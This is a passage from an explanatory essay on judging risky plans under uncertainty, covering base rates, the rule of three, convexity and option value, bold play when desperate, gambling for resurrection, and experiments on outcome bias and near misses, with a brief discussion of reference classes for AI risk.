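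Stone and colleagues also guarded against overconfidence by never putting a sensor's chance of detection above 90 per cent, because estimates from manufacturers and operators tend to be optimistic. Aircraft had looked for floating debris for almost six days without seeing any, which surprised the analysts so much that they put the chance that the search had been ineffective for some unknown reason at 70 per cent. Someone who checks a plan can make the same allowance. If a check is expected to find 99 per cent of flaws, but there is one chance in five that it was looking for the wrong thing altogether, d falls to 79 per cent. A clean result then raises a plan's chance of working from 1 per cent to about 5 per cent, instead of 50.

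### Where the starting probability comes from

People usually argue about the other number in the formula, p. The best way to estimate it is to look at how similar plans have turned out. Kohavi and Dmitriev (2016) report that, in experiments at Microsoft, about a third of new ideas improved what they were meant to improve, a third made no clear difference and a third made things worse. The teams had expected all of these ideas to help. A new feature with no known flaw therefore has about a one-in-three chance of being an improvement.

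Sometimes there are few similar cases. The Flight 447 analysts had data from only nine earlier accidents in which airliners went out of control at cruising altitude. They combined these data with two other sources of information, using weights they chose by judgment after talking to the investigators. They had to rely on judgment because nobody could repeat the crash 1,000 times and record where the aircraft came down.

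When a plan has no close precedents, people disagree about which cases are similar. The blogger Scott Alexander describes this in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a reply to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody can foresee what AI will do and that we should go ahead with it. If we count AI among the hundred or so major inventions since agriculture, the risk that it kills everyone looks close to zero, because none of the others did. If we count it among the dozen or so times that a more intelligent species succeeded an earlier one, the risk looks close to 100 per cent, because by Alexander's count the earlier species died out every time. He borrows the name "reference class tennis" for this kind of dispute. People estimating whether a particular AI design would be safe face the same difficulty.

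Alexander accuses Cowen of the safe uncertainty fallacy, which is to reason that because we have no idea what will happen, everything will be fine. If astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth, nobody would know what it would do, but this would be no reason to relax. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want and giving each a 1 per cent chance wouldn't help either, since someone could make the danger look as small as they liked by inventing more harmless possibilities.

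A more defensible version of Cowen's argument is that people have been bad at predicting the effects of new technology, so a long argument for one outcome should not move us far from the base rate, meaning how often such outcomes have happened in the past. This rule is sensible where a base rate exists, but Alexander complains that Cowen does not say which one to use, or why.

It is equally fallacious to assume that a plan will fail just because nobody knows why it would work. Alexander holds that someone who is totally uncertain whether a statement is true should give it a probability of 50 per cent, and that anyone who prefers another number has to argue for it, whether they are sure of failure or of success.

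A low estimate can still be right when we have some knowledge to base it on. Alexander expects an untested drug not to cure cancer because most things don't. Likewise, we understand how a three-digit lock works, so we can say that a number chosen blindly has one chance in 1,000 of opening it.

The 50 per cent rule gives different results depending on whether we apply it to a whole plan or to each of its steps. If a plan has ten untried, independent steps that all have to work, applying the rule to the whole plan gives it a 50 per cent chance of success, while applying it to each step gives the plan about one chance in 1,000. Alexander's objection to counting scenarios, that the result depends on how someone divides up the possibilities, therefore also applies to his own rule. We can't derive a value for p from total ignorance, so anyone who proposes one has to use some information about plans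 of that kind.

### How long a clean record has to be

When a plan can be tried many times, its track record can do much of the work of an agreed value of p, even if nobody understands the plan. If each trial fails with probability r, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ. We can find the failure rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives r ≈ 3/n

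Under what statisticians call the rule of three, if a method has gone 300 trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 1 per cent. A method with a higher rate would very probably have failed at least once by then.

Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations with no serious accidents. None of the reports he examined mentioned a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. Yet the upper bound on the rate of such injuries ranged from 0.4% for the largest series to 12% for the smallest. The Space Shuttle made about two dozen safe flights before its first disaster, and a record of that length cannot rule out a loss rate of one flight in nine.

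A method with a clean record can still be worse than the one it replaces. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new contrast agent, a substance doctors give patients to make X-ray images clearer. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 15 patients out of every 10,000. None of the first 167 patients to receive the new one has such a reaction, which gives an upper bound of 1.8 per cent on its rate of serious reactions, twelve times the old agent's rate. Even if the new agent were twice as dangerous as the old one, there would be a 61 per cent chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients. Bringing the upper bound down to the old agent's rate would take about 2,000 patients without a reaction.

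The rule assumes that the trials are independent and all have the same chance of failure. If all 167 patients received the agent from one unusually pure batch, we learn little about the next batch. The rule also assumes that someone would have noticed a failure and recorded it. A surgeon who never sees his patients after they go home can have a perfect record even if many of them become ill. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* therefore advises anyone who reads that a drug had no serious side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they followed, and for how long.

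Most importantly, the next use has to be like the earlier ones. If we treat each daily crossing by the farmer's cattle as a separate trial, their ten safe years put the upper bound on the risk of the next crossing at less than 1 in 1,000. But that bound may not hold if the farmer wants to drive a loaded tractor along their path, because a mine designed to destroy vehicles may not go off under a cow but will go off under the tractor. The farmer can't tell from the record alone whether the change from cow to tractor matters. He needs to know something about what sets off a mine, and the walker can use the same knowledge to conclude that she is probably safe, since she weighs less than a cow.

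Understanding can also make a short record more convincing. Winkler and colleagues suppose that doctors had good reason beforehand to expect the new agent to be about as safe as the old one. They represent this as an initial estimate of 0.15 per cent for the reaction rate, with a 95 per cent chance that the true rate is below 0.75 per cent. After 167 patients without a reaction, the chance that the next patient has one falls to 0.022 per cent. This is far below the 1.8 per cent bound, but it is only as reliable as the doctors' reasons for thinking the two agents are alike.

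### Small losses and the freedom to discard

The essayist and former options trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb thinks people overrate understanding. *Understanding Is a Poor Substitute for Convexity (Antifragility)* (Taleb, 2012) describes a cook who adds a spice to hummus, tastes it, and keeps the new recipe only if it is better. The cook needs no theory of flavour. A bad spice spoils one bowl, while a good one improves every bowl she makes afterwards. Taleb calls an activity convex when random variation can help it more than hurt it. He says the first antimicrobial drugs came from hundreds of similar trials by researchers such as Gerhard Domagk, who tested dyes without much understanding of the biology.

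The advantage comes from being free to discard the failures. Suppose each new spice is equally likely to make the hummus better by 1 or worse by 1. A cook who had to keep every change would gain nothing on average, but if she keeps only the improvements, she gains 0.5 per attempt, before the cost of ingredients. With stranger spices that make it better or worse by 3, she gains 1.5. More uncertainty makes experimenting more valuable, because she keeps the larger gains and discards the larger losses. The same applies to Microsoft's experiments. If the harmful third of ideas does as much damage as the helpful third does good, launching them all achieves nothing on average, while testing them first and dropping the harmful ones produces a gain.

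In a talk, *Trial With Small Error* (2013), Taleb describes a computer simulation that compared two people. One was intelligent and knew where he was going, but had no convexity in his payoffs. The other had no idea where he was going, but his losses were small and his gains large, and he did far better. This shows that convexity can be worth more than knowledge, but not that knowledge is worth little, because Taleb let only the ignorant person discard failures. If both could discard them, the one who knew more could reach the same discoveries with fewer wasted attempts.

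Taleb does not recommend trial and error everywhere. He points out that errors also make planes crash and buildings collapse, and he insists that they have to be small. A simple gamble shows how much depends on this. Each round costs 1 and has a 2 per cent chance of paying 100. The average gain is:

0.02 × 100 − 1 = 1

Most rounds lose, and a player has a 36 per cent chance of winning nothing in 50 rounds, so she needs enough money to keep playing. This is one reason why Taleb recommends many small trials over one large one. Now add a 1 per cent chance in each round of losing 1,000:

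0.02 × 100 − 1 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9

The gamble is now terrible, but a player may take a while to find out. She has a 61 per cent chance of getting through 50 rounds without the large loss, and she may well be ahead at that point. The gamble is worth playing only if the chance of the large loss is below 0.1 per cent. By the rule of three, she would need about 3,000 rounds without such a loss to show that the chance is that low.

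She could skip those rounds if she had another reason to be sure that her losses were capped, such as a contract that limits them to her stake. The cook has such a reason. She doesn't know why cumin improves hummus, but she knows that it isn't poisonous. People don't need to understand where their gains come from if they understand enough to know that they can't lose much. Someone tasting unfamiliar mushrooms lacks that knowledge, even though each taste seems to carry as little risk as the cook's.

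Critics have told Taleb that he is recommending lottery tickets, since their buyers also risk only a small stake. He replies that lottery tickets are overpriced and have a maximum prize, while the gains from research have no known limit. This is a fair answer for research as a whole, but it doesn't show that a particular project is worth its cost. If the chance of winning 100 were 0.5 per cent instead of 2, the player would lose 0.5 per round on average, even though her losses are capped. She still needs a reason to think the gains are large and frequent enough to outweigh her losses.

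### Waiting when a loss cannot be undone

The cook can throw away a bad batch, but some plans can't be undone. Suppose a farming district could release a foreign insect to control a weed, but could never remove it afterwards. There is a 60 per cent chance that the insect will eat only the weed, a gain of 100 for the district, and a 40 per cent chance that it will also attack crops, a loss of 100. Releasing the insect now is worth 20 on average, which might seem reason enough to do it.

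But if a year of tests in a sealed greenhouse would show what the insect eats, and would cost 10 including the delay, waiting is better. The district would release the insect only if it turned out to be safe:

0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50

Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open in this way option value. It depends on the loss being hard to reverse. If the district could get rid of the insects quickly, at a total cost of 10 for the damage and the clean-up, releasing them now would be worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 10 = 56, and there would be no reason to wait.

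The value of a delay also depends on learning something from it. If the tests had only some chance d of revealing a harmful insect, they would save the district 40 × d on average, so they would be worth their cost only if d was above 25 per cent. A district that postpones the release for a year without testing anything loses a year. Taleb makes a related claim about plans in general, that five one-year options in a row are worth far more than a single five-year option. Someone with the one-year options can use what they have learned at the end of each year instead of being committed for all five.

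Waiting has no such advantage for the walker with the fire behind her. She would learn nothing about the mines by standing at the gate, and she could not undo the choice to stay there either.

### Choosing without a definite probability

In the insect example, the chance of harm was exactly 40 per cent. For many plans nobody can defend a figure like that, and choosing one that sounds neutral does not solve the problem. Statisticians have several standard ways to represent having no prior information about a failure rate, and Winkler and colleagues found that these give conflicting results when no failures have occurred yet. For the contrast agent, the upper bound after 167 patients could be from almost zero to 1.8 per cent, depending on the method. With only ten patients, it could be as high as 24 per cent.

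One answer is to make the best estimate available and act on it. Alexander says we have to do this if we can't prove something either way. Winkler and his colleagues agree that people should use everything they know, and also report how uncertain they are. They warn against using a pessimistic number to be on the safe side. They had a personal reason for thinking about this, because Smith's newborn daughter Casey had tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder in an experimental screening programme that had correctly cleared about 13,000 babies before her.

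The chance that Casey had the disorder depended largely on how often the test gave false alarms. It had never given one. Applying the rule of three, a cautious statistician would assume the highest rate compatible with that record, about 1 in 4,300. A positive result means less when false alarms are more common, and at this rate Casey's chance of having the disorder was less than 2 per cent. Using the authors' best estimate of the false alarm rate, her chance was about 5 per cent. The supposedly cautious assumption would have made her parents and doctors less worried than they should have been.

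Other theorists reply that nobody should have to act on a single probability they can't defend. In a well-known example from 1961, the economist Daniel Ellsberg described two urns. One holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn, whether the bet is on red or black. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn is consistent with both preferences. If they think red is less than 50 per cent likely there, they should think black is more than 50 per cent likely, and should prefer that urn when betting on black. Defenders of the preference say it is reasonable to consider a range of probabilities and choose the option that does best under its least favourable probability.

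These two approaches recommend different contrast agents. The new agent is safer than the old one on the doctors' best estimate, but much more dangerous if its true rate is the 1.8 per cent upper bound. In other cases the approaches agree. If the chance of losing 1,000 in the gamble is between 0.5 and 1 per cent, the gamble is a bad bet at every value in that range, so nobody needs to decide which value is correct. It therefore makes sense to check whether the choice changes within the range before arguing about the exact probability.

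The rule of preparing for the worst has a serious difficulty in desperate situations. Suppose the walker has one chance in a hundred of surviving the fire if she stays at the gate, and knows nothing about how many of the paths are mined. In the worst case all of them are, and crossing would certainly kill her. Under the rule she should therefore stay and almost certainly burn, although crossing might be perfectly safe. A defender of the rule could answer that she should leave out such extreme assumptions. If she can be confident that at least one path in twenty is clear, crossing gives her at least a 5 per cent chance, and under the rule she should go. But she then needs a reason for choosing one in twenty as the limit, and that limit can be as hard to defend as a single probability.

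## When a long shot is the best choice

When every safer course leads to disaster, a risk that would normally be foolish can be sensible, as it is for the walker with the fire behind her. A result in the mathematics of gambling makes this precise.

### Bold play

Suppose a refugee has 100 in cash and needs 200 by morning to pay for a place on a boat. The captain won't accept less, so 199 is as useless to her as nothing. Her only way to raise the money is to bet on red at a roulette table. The wheel has 38 pockets, 18 of them red, and each bet pays even money. She plays until she has either 200 or nothing.

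Siegrist, in *How to Gamble If You Must*, compares two ways of playing, based on a book by Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage. In timid play she bets 1 at a time. In bold play she bets everything she has, or just enough to reach her goal if that is less. Bold play here means staking the whole 100 on one spin, which succeeds 18 times in 38, or 47 per cent of the time. If p is her chance of winning a bet (18/38) and q her chance of losing it (20/38), timid play succeeds with probability:

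((q/p)¹⁰⁰ − 1) / ((q/p)²⁰⁰ − 1) ≈ 1/38,000

Using the same formula for larger fixed bets gives chances in between.

| Size of each bet | Chance of turning 100 into 200 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 47% |
| 50 | 45% |
| 25 | 40% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 1 | 0.003% |

On average she loses a nineteenth of whatever she stakes, so staking 100 once costs her about 5. Timid play lasts about 1,900 bets on average, and over that many the casino's advantage almost always leaves her with nothing. She can reach 200 only by being lucky, and over many small bets good and bad luck tend to cancel out.

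She ends with either 200 or nothing, so her average final sum is 200 multiplied by her chance of success. Unfavourable bets lower that average below the 100 she started with, so no system of betting could give her as much as a 50 per cent chance. Dubins and Savage proved that no strategy does better than bold play when the odds are unfavourable.

Bold play sometimes means betting only part of her money. If she starts with 150, she bets 50, so that a loss leaves her 100 for a second attempt, and her chance of success is 72 per cent. Some other strategies do equally well. With 125, she could bet 75 straight away or bet 25 first, and her chance is 59 per cent either way if she plays correctly afterwards.

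If the odds are in her favour, she should make small bets instead. On a wheel with 20 red pockets out of 38, staking 100 at once succeeds 53 per cent of the time, while betting 1 at a time fails only about once in 38,000. So she has to know which kind of wheel she is playing. If she thinks the two kinds are equally likely, bold play and timid play each give her an even chance. She can do better by starting with bets of 1 and switching to bold play if her money falls to 75. This succeeds about 65 per cent of the time, because she will seldom fall to 75 on a good wheel, and on a bad one she still has enough left for a bold attempt. But it may take thousands of spins, and she may not have time for that in one night.

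The result also depends on her having no use for any sum below 200. If 100 would buy her a month's safety on shore, she might do better not to play, since every bet loses money on average. Even for a gambler who cares only about reaching a goal, bold play is not best in every game. *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted* lists several variants. Bold play remains best in a version of red and black where the goal rises with inflation, but in some other unfavourable games it is not best for someone who values reaching the goal sooner.

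### Below a survival threshold

A small bird in winter has a similar problem, because it must eat enough before dark to survive the night. Suppose it has time to visit one more feeder. One feeder always holds 10 seeds, and the other is equally likely to hold none or 20. If the bird needs 8 more seeds, it should choose the steady feeder, where it is sure to get enough. If it needs 15, it should choose the other, because it has an even chance of surviving there and would certainly die if it chose the steady one. Biologists call this the energy budget rule. An animal should seek risk when it is falling short of its needs and avoid risk when it is on course to meet them.

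If the bird needs 25 seeds, neither feeder can save it, so it has no reason to prefer the risky one. *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* describes a revised rule in which animals with very low or very high reserves are indifferent to risk. Similarly, a person's desperate situation justifies a gamble only if winning would be enough to get them out of it.

The same article describes the experiment that started this research, in which Caraco and his colleagues offered songbirds called yellow-eyed juncos a choice between a steady feeder and a variable one with the same average. The birds preferred the steady feeder when they had plenty of energy and the variable one when they were short of it. However, *A marker of biological ageing predicts adult risk preference in European starlings* notes that an extensive literature gives the rule only weak support. In a later experiment, reported in *Risk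 preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*, rats avoided risky feeding places when the next place was close by. When it was far away, and food was therefore harder to get, they spent as long in risky places as in steady ones. They became less cautious, as the rule predicts, but did not prefer the risky places. The rule also assumes that an animal knows the odds, but real animals have to learn them from experience.

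People follow the rule fairly well when an experimenter sets a clear threshold. In *Maintaining Homeostasis by Decision-Making*, people played a foraging game in which they could starve. Their chance of starving predicted their choices better than standard economic models did, even when they had to work out that chance over three steps.

*Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking* (de Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle, 2025) used monthly surveys of 472 British and French adults to test whether real poverty has the same effect. The paper assumes that people try hard to stay above a desperation threshold, the level of resources that covers their basic needs. Suppose someone can have €400 for certain or a 50 per cent chance of €800. If she is €300 short of her rent, she should take the €400, but if she is €600 short, only the gamble can pay the rent. People just above the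 threshold should be especially cautious, because a small loss would take them below it.

The survey asked people to choose between a 50 per cent chance of €800 and a certain sum, which rose in steps from €100 to €700. In 6 per cent of all answers, people showed extreme risk-taking by turning down a certain €500 or more for the gamble. The figure was 12 per cent among the 5 per cent of answers from people who felt least secure about money, work and housing. Extreme caution was also more common in this group. In 24 per cent of their answers, they refused every gamble, even when the certain sum was only €100, compared with 17 per cent overall.

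The model predicts this mixture of caution and risk-taking in a group of people near the threshold, some just above it and some just below. The evidence that people switch from one to the other at a particular level is weaker. De Courson and colleagues found a switch with one statistical method when they measured how secure people felt, but no clear switch when they compared people's incomes with their unavoidable costs. Anxious people might also both feel poorer and answer questions about gambles differently. The gambles were hypothetical, and the same survey data had shown that people tended to take fewer risks in months when their own finances got worse.

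De Courson and colleagues also mention a study of four groups of herders. The herders could keep camels, which survive droughts, or smaller livestock, which are more productive but riskier. In three of the groups, the poorest households kept mostly the smaller animals. This fits the model, but poor households may have been unable to afford camels.

Real thresholds may also be less sharp than the one in the refugee's case. *Why do inequality and deprivation produce high crime and low trust?* quotes the political scientist James Scott, who wrote that peasants in Southeast Asia faced something more like a "danger zone" than an exact level. In such a zone, getting partway to safety has some value. If the landlord would accept €400 now and wait for the rest, the tenant should take the certain money after all.

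### Better options now or later

The refugee had only the roulette table and the bird had only two feeders. Most people have more options, and a gamble has to be better than the best alternative. If a careful plan has a 10 per cent chance of success and a gamble has a 5 per cent chance, the gamble is a mistake, even though both plans will probably fail. People can easily miss this if they treat the careful plan's 10 per cent as zero. The same comparison applies when a dying patient considers a last-resort treatment, since ordinary care may still offer some chance.

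An option can also look worse than it is because its benefits come later. Suppose a shipwrecked sailor on a raft can see an island and has a 10 per cent chance of reaching it if she swims. Each day there is a 5 per cent chance that a ship will find her, and she has enough water for five days. If she compares swimming with one day's wait, she will swim. But her chance of rescue over five days is:

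1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

If she would still be strong enough to swim on the last day, waiting first gives her about a 30 per cent chance overall. But if she has water for only two days and would then be too weak to swim, waiting gives her slightly less than a 10 per cent chance, and she should go now.

*Rebel Tactics* (2023) describes this kind of waiting in war. Leaders of a rebel group close to defeat often keep up irregular fighting for longer than is in their short-term interest, because the group must survive to benefit from a change in economic or military conditions. This is especially true when conditions are volatile. That volatility would also be a reason not to risk the whole group in one last battle, since a better opportunity might come next month.

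### When other people bear the loss

Some gambles are attractive only because somebody else will pay if they fail. Suppose a bank owes its depositors 100 but has assets worth only 95. If it closes now, its owners get nothing and the government's deposit insurance has to pay the missing 5. The owners could instead put everything into a venture with a 10 per cent chance of raising the assets to 150 and a 90 per cent chance of reducing them to 60. The table shows the average result for each side.

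| | Close now | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Owners receive | 0 | 0.1 × 50 = 5 |
| Insurer pays | 5 | 0.9 × 40 = 36 |

The owners gain 5 on average from the gamble and the insurer loses 31, for a combined loss of 26. Economists call this gambling for resurrection. To the owners it looks like the refugee's bet, because they have nothing left to lose and only a large win would help them. But here the insurer bears the loss.

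In *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?*, Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz (2019) found that distressed American banks usually did not behave like this, although many economists have expected failing banks to do so. They studied thousands of banks from 1985 to 1994 and from 2005 to 2014, and counted a bank as distressed if it was in the weakest tenth on two measures of financial strength. On average, distressed banks raised new capital, cut dividends and reduced their lending growth, and their risk fell over the following year. They reached the same conclusion in *How Important is Moral Hazard for Distressed Banks?* (2020).

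Regulators may have prevented some gambles, and managers who want to keep their reputations have reason to be careful. But roughly four in five of these distressed banks could expect to survive the next three years, so they still had something to lose. In the threshold model, most were probably above the threshold, where caution makes sense. An average can also hide a few banks that gamble heavily. Ben-David and colleagues cite research finding that Icelandic banks refinanced loans to their owners and other big borrowers after the financial turmoil of August 2007, which is consistent with gambling for resurrection.

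Political leaders can have similar incentives in a war. In *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, Downs and Rocke (1994) analyse a head of state who knows more than the citizens about a foreign intervention. In *Risky but Rational*, Goemans and Fey (2008) show that leaders may gamble even when everybody has the same information. In their model, leaders care only about staying in office, and their supporters judge them by the result of the war. A leader who expects a result bad enough to remove him has little to fear from a worse one, so he may choose a risky strategy even if it doesn't improve the result on average.

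Goemans and Fey apply this to Germany's decision in January 1917 to begin unrestricted submarine warfare, attacking neutral ships as well as enemy ones. German leaders expected to lose a long war. They hoped the submarines would force Britain to negotiate, but expected the attacks to bring the United States into the war against them. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, objected that nobody could prove the campaign would succeed or fail, and asked what position Germany would be in if the admirals were wrong. The Admiralty asked in return what position he expected Germany to be in by autumn if it had not used its submarines properly and exhaustion forced it to beg for peace.

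This was a fair question, but it left his unanswered. The admirals also had to compare a peace made out of exhaustion in the autumn with defeat by a stronger alliance that included the United States. Bethmann Hollweg thought failure would bring the worst possible end.

Goemans and Fey argue that Germany's rulers needed a profitable peace more than the country did. The rulers wanted land and reparations to reward the people for their sacrifices, because they feared that reform or revolution would otherwise follow. British leaders also had to satisfy a growing working class, and did so partly by extending the vote. Germany's rulers could have offered reforms too, but many of them feared losing their privileges at least as much as they feared defeat. Most German soldiers and civilians did not share these reasons for rejecting a moderate peace.

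The campaign began on 1 February, and the United States declared war in April. Between those dates, a revolution overthrew the Tsar of Russia. Russia, one of Germany's main enemies, left the war the following year. German leaders could not have counted on this in January. But by the time Russia left, they had made an enemy of the United States and could not take full advantage of Russia's exit.

One case can't show how often leaders gamble in this way, and Goemans and Fey say it is no substitute for a test on many wars. Croco, in *Peace at What Price?*, says some leaders prolong a war for a related reason, their own culpability for it.

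Ordinary people may also harm others when they are desperate. In the small experimental societies of *Desperation and inequality increase stealing*, falling below a desperation threshold led participants to steal from one another, which reduced trust and destroyed cooperation. Participants stood to lose only a small cash bonus, so the experiment is a weak guide to how people behave in real hardship.

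It can still be right to gamble with other people's lives or money. A captain may take his crew through a dangerous channel if all of them will otherwise drown, because they face the same alternative as he does. A useful check is whether the people who would bear the loss would accept the gamble if they knew the odds and the other options; the bank's insurer, for example, would refuse.

### Choosing between long shots

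Even when a gamble is justified, someone still has to choose which one to take. The argument that everything else will fail doesn't help, because it supports every long shot equally. If the walker can see no difference between the ten paths across the field, she may as well pick one at random. But if one of them has fresh cattle tracks, she should take that path. She may still be unlikely to get across, but the tracks are a reason to expect that path to be safer than the others.

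Small differences matter a great deal when all the chances are low. Switching from a plan with a 1 per cent chance to one with a 4 per cent chance makes success four times as likely. People in a desperate situation therefore have a strong reason to keep comparing plans while they have time.

People may also be able to try more than one long shot. If twenty groups each try a different plan with a 5 per cent chance, and the plans succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. But if the plans all depend on the same doubtful theory, so that all work if it is true and all fail if it is false, the chance remains 5 per cent.

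A long shot can easily look better than it is when it depends on several hopeful assumptions. Suppose some climbers have run out of food in a mountain hut and plan to walk out at night. They will get down only if the storm stops by midnight, the river has frozen hard enough to cross, the path is visible under the snow, and there is food in the next hut. Each of these seems as likely as not. If they are independent, the chance that all four are true is:

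0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625

The plan has about a 6 per cent chance of working, although no single part of it seems unlikely. Another plan that depends on one thing with only a 10 per cent chance of being true is better if nothing else could go wrong with it. The climbers might still reject that plan because the one thing it depends on is so unlikely.

The assumptions may not be independent. A cold, clear night would both end the storm and freeze the river. If the first assumption has a 50 per cent chance, and each of the other three has an 80 per cent chance once the earlier ones are true, the plan has about a 26 per cent chance. Assumptions can also conflict. If only a thaw could uncover the path, the same thaw would melt the ice on the river. The climbers therefore have to ask how likely each assumption is if the earlier ones are true.

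They can also check some of their assumptions before committing to the plan. If the river is close to the hut, they can first see whether it is frozen. If it is, the chance that the original plan will work doubles to 12.5 per cent. If they find open water, they can go back to the hut and try something else.

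## How people judge and learn from success in experiments

If the climbers get down safely, they will probably conclude that their plan was good, and so will most people who hear the story. But its chance of working was about 6 per cent whether or not they survive. Psychologists have tested how much a result changes people's opinion of a decision when they already know the odds.

### The same decision with different endings

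Outcome bias is judging the quality of a decision by a result the decider could not have foreseen. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five experiments that tested for it. In the first, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania read 15 short accounts of medical decisions. In one account, a 55-year-old man has stopped working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of people who have it die from it. His doctor decides to go ahead. The operation succeeds in one version of the account, and the man dies in another.

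The students rated the thinking behind each decision from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). On average they gave the doctor 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all matched pairs of cases, the average gap was 0.7 points. Students gave the successful version the higher rating in 44 per cent of pairs and the unsuccessful one in 9 per cent. They rated the rest equally, partly because each student saw both versions and many repeated the answer they remembered giving earlier.

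Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether results ought to count. Seven said no and one was unsure, but the seven had still rated successes higher on average. The four students who believed they had ignored the results were all mistaken.

Students might have suspected that the doctor knew something the story left out, so the third experiment used gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where no one could know more than the stated odds. Forty students read about a man who could have $200 for certain or an 80 per cent chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. On a scale from −30 to 30, they rated his decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200 instead, they rated that decision at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

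In the fourth experiment, 29 students also predicted how competent a doctor would be in future, on a scale from 0 to 100. They knew that hospital staff carried out the operation, so the result was no evidence of the doctor's surgical skill. Even among students who thought results should not affect the prediction, doctors whose patients did well scored 3.4 points higher. The difference is small, but it suggests that luck can influence whom people trust to make later decisions.

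The last experiment tested this more directly, with 111 students on a course that Baron taught. Each student imagined a fellow student drawing cards for the two of them, and each of the two would win $20 if a card was red. One deck had 26 red cards and 26 black, and the other had an unknown mixture. In one version, the fellow student tried the unknown deck and won, then switched to the ordinary deck and won again. In another, the fellow student tried the decks in the same order and lost both times.

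Switching makes more sense after losing, because a black card suggests that the unknown deck has more black cards, and a red card suggests the opposite. The unlucky player therefore chose better. But of the 29 students who read about the two wins, 13 became more willing to let the player choose for them again and only one became less willing. Of the 29 who read about the two losses, three became more willing and 12 became less willing. The others did not change their minds. No student saw two versions of the same story, so they can't have guessed by comparing versions that the result was supposed to matter.

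Baron and Hershey thought that a result might draw attention to the arguments on one side of a decision. For example, a death during surgery might make the risk of death seem more important. Their second experiment, with 41 students, supported this for doctors' decisions to operate, but not for patients' decisions or for decisions about tests. Another possible explanation is that some people think of luck as a lasting trait. One participant wrote that a good result showed the doctor "has good luck with his decisions".

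These were small groups of students at one university. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass story with 692 adults recruited through a website for paid online tasks. They registered their predictions and planned analysis before collecting the data. Each person read only one of four versions. The table gives the average ratings on the original scale from −3 to 3.

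| Who decided | Operation succeeded | Operation failed |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| The patient | 1.76 | 0.90 |

These gaps are larger than the original ones, perhaps because nobody could repeat a rating they had given to another version. But even after a failure, people on average thought the decision was slightly more right than wrong. Aiyer and colleagues used only one story. No group read it without an ending, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from people overrating successes and how much from underrating failures.

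The adults also differed from the students on whether results should count. Only 44 adults said results should not count, and these 44 still rated successes higher, at 1.71 against 0.96. Most of the others said results should count, so they were not breaking a rule they accepted. However, they answered this question after rating the decision, and some may have been defending the rating they had just given.

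Experienced people with a lot to lose seem to make the same mistake. Aiyer and colleagues cite research finding that basketball coaches are more likely to change their strategy after a loss than after a win, even if the loss was so narrow that it is weak evidence about the strategy.

### When a result is fair evidence

Baron and Hershey think that people should sometimes consider results when judging decisions. Their participants knew everything that the decider knew, but people who judge real decisions usually don't. If all we know is that a patient died, it is reasonable to suspect that the decision to operate was bad, especially when the decider has a motive to mislead us about what he knew.

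Suppose that half of a hospital's decisions to operate are sound, with a 5 per cent risk of death, and half are reckless, with a 40 per cent risk. An inspector can't tell which kind she is looking at. If the patient died, the chance that the decision was reckless is:

0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05) ≈ 89%

If the patient lived, it is:

0.60 / (0.60 + 0.95) ≈ 39%

The inspector is right to learn from the result in both cases, but she learns much more from a death than from a survival. Most patients survive even reckless operations, so one success is weak evidence that the decision was sound. If she then finds a record showing that the surgeon knew the risk was 5 per cent, she can learn nothing more about his judgment from the death.

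People who are unsure of the odds can also use results to correct their estimates for next time. For example, someone who draws cards from an unknown deck and puts them back learns something about its mixture. The bias is to correct estimates in the same way when the odds are known, as with an ordinary deck, where the draws add no information about the mixture.

One defence of the participants is that they may not have believed the stories. Few real doctors know that a risk is exactly 8 per cent, and a death might make a reader suspect that it was higher for this patient. Baron and Hershey accept that this is possible, but argue that the judgment is still biased if the reader has no good reason for the suspicion. The results from the roulette gambles, which showed the clearest bias, are harder to explain this way.

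It can also be reasonable to punish people more severely for worse results, because it is often hard to find out what they knew, and serious harm is a clue to how careless they were. Baron and Hershey therefore asked about the quality of the thinking instead of blame.

### Projects saved by chance

An inspector who learns from results should pay particular attention to near misses, events that ended well but nearly ended badly. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, argue that organisations find it harder to learn from near misses than from obvious failures. They suggest that managers count a near miss as a success and then feel safer.

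In a 2011 article for managers, *How to Avoid Catastrophe*, Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen describe the experiments. Business students, NASA staff and contractors in the space industry rated a project manager in charge of launching an unmanned spacecraft. Under time pressure, he had skipped an investigation of a possible design flaw and a review by colleagues. In one version, the mission succeeds. In the second, the flaw causes a problem after launch, but the spacecraft can still send its data because of where the sun happens to be. In the third, the same problem occurs, but the sun is in the wrong place and the spacecraft is lost.

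Participants judged the manager about as favourably after the near miss as after the success, and less favourably after the failure. This is worse than ordinary outcome bias. A reader of the success version might reasonably wonder whether the flaw was real, but the near miss and the failure both show that it was. Those two versions differed only in the position of the sun, so someone who used results only as evidence would have rated the manager about equally in them.

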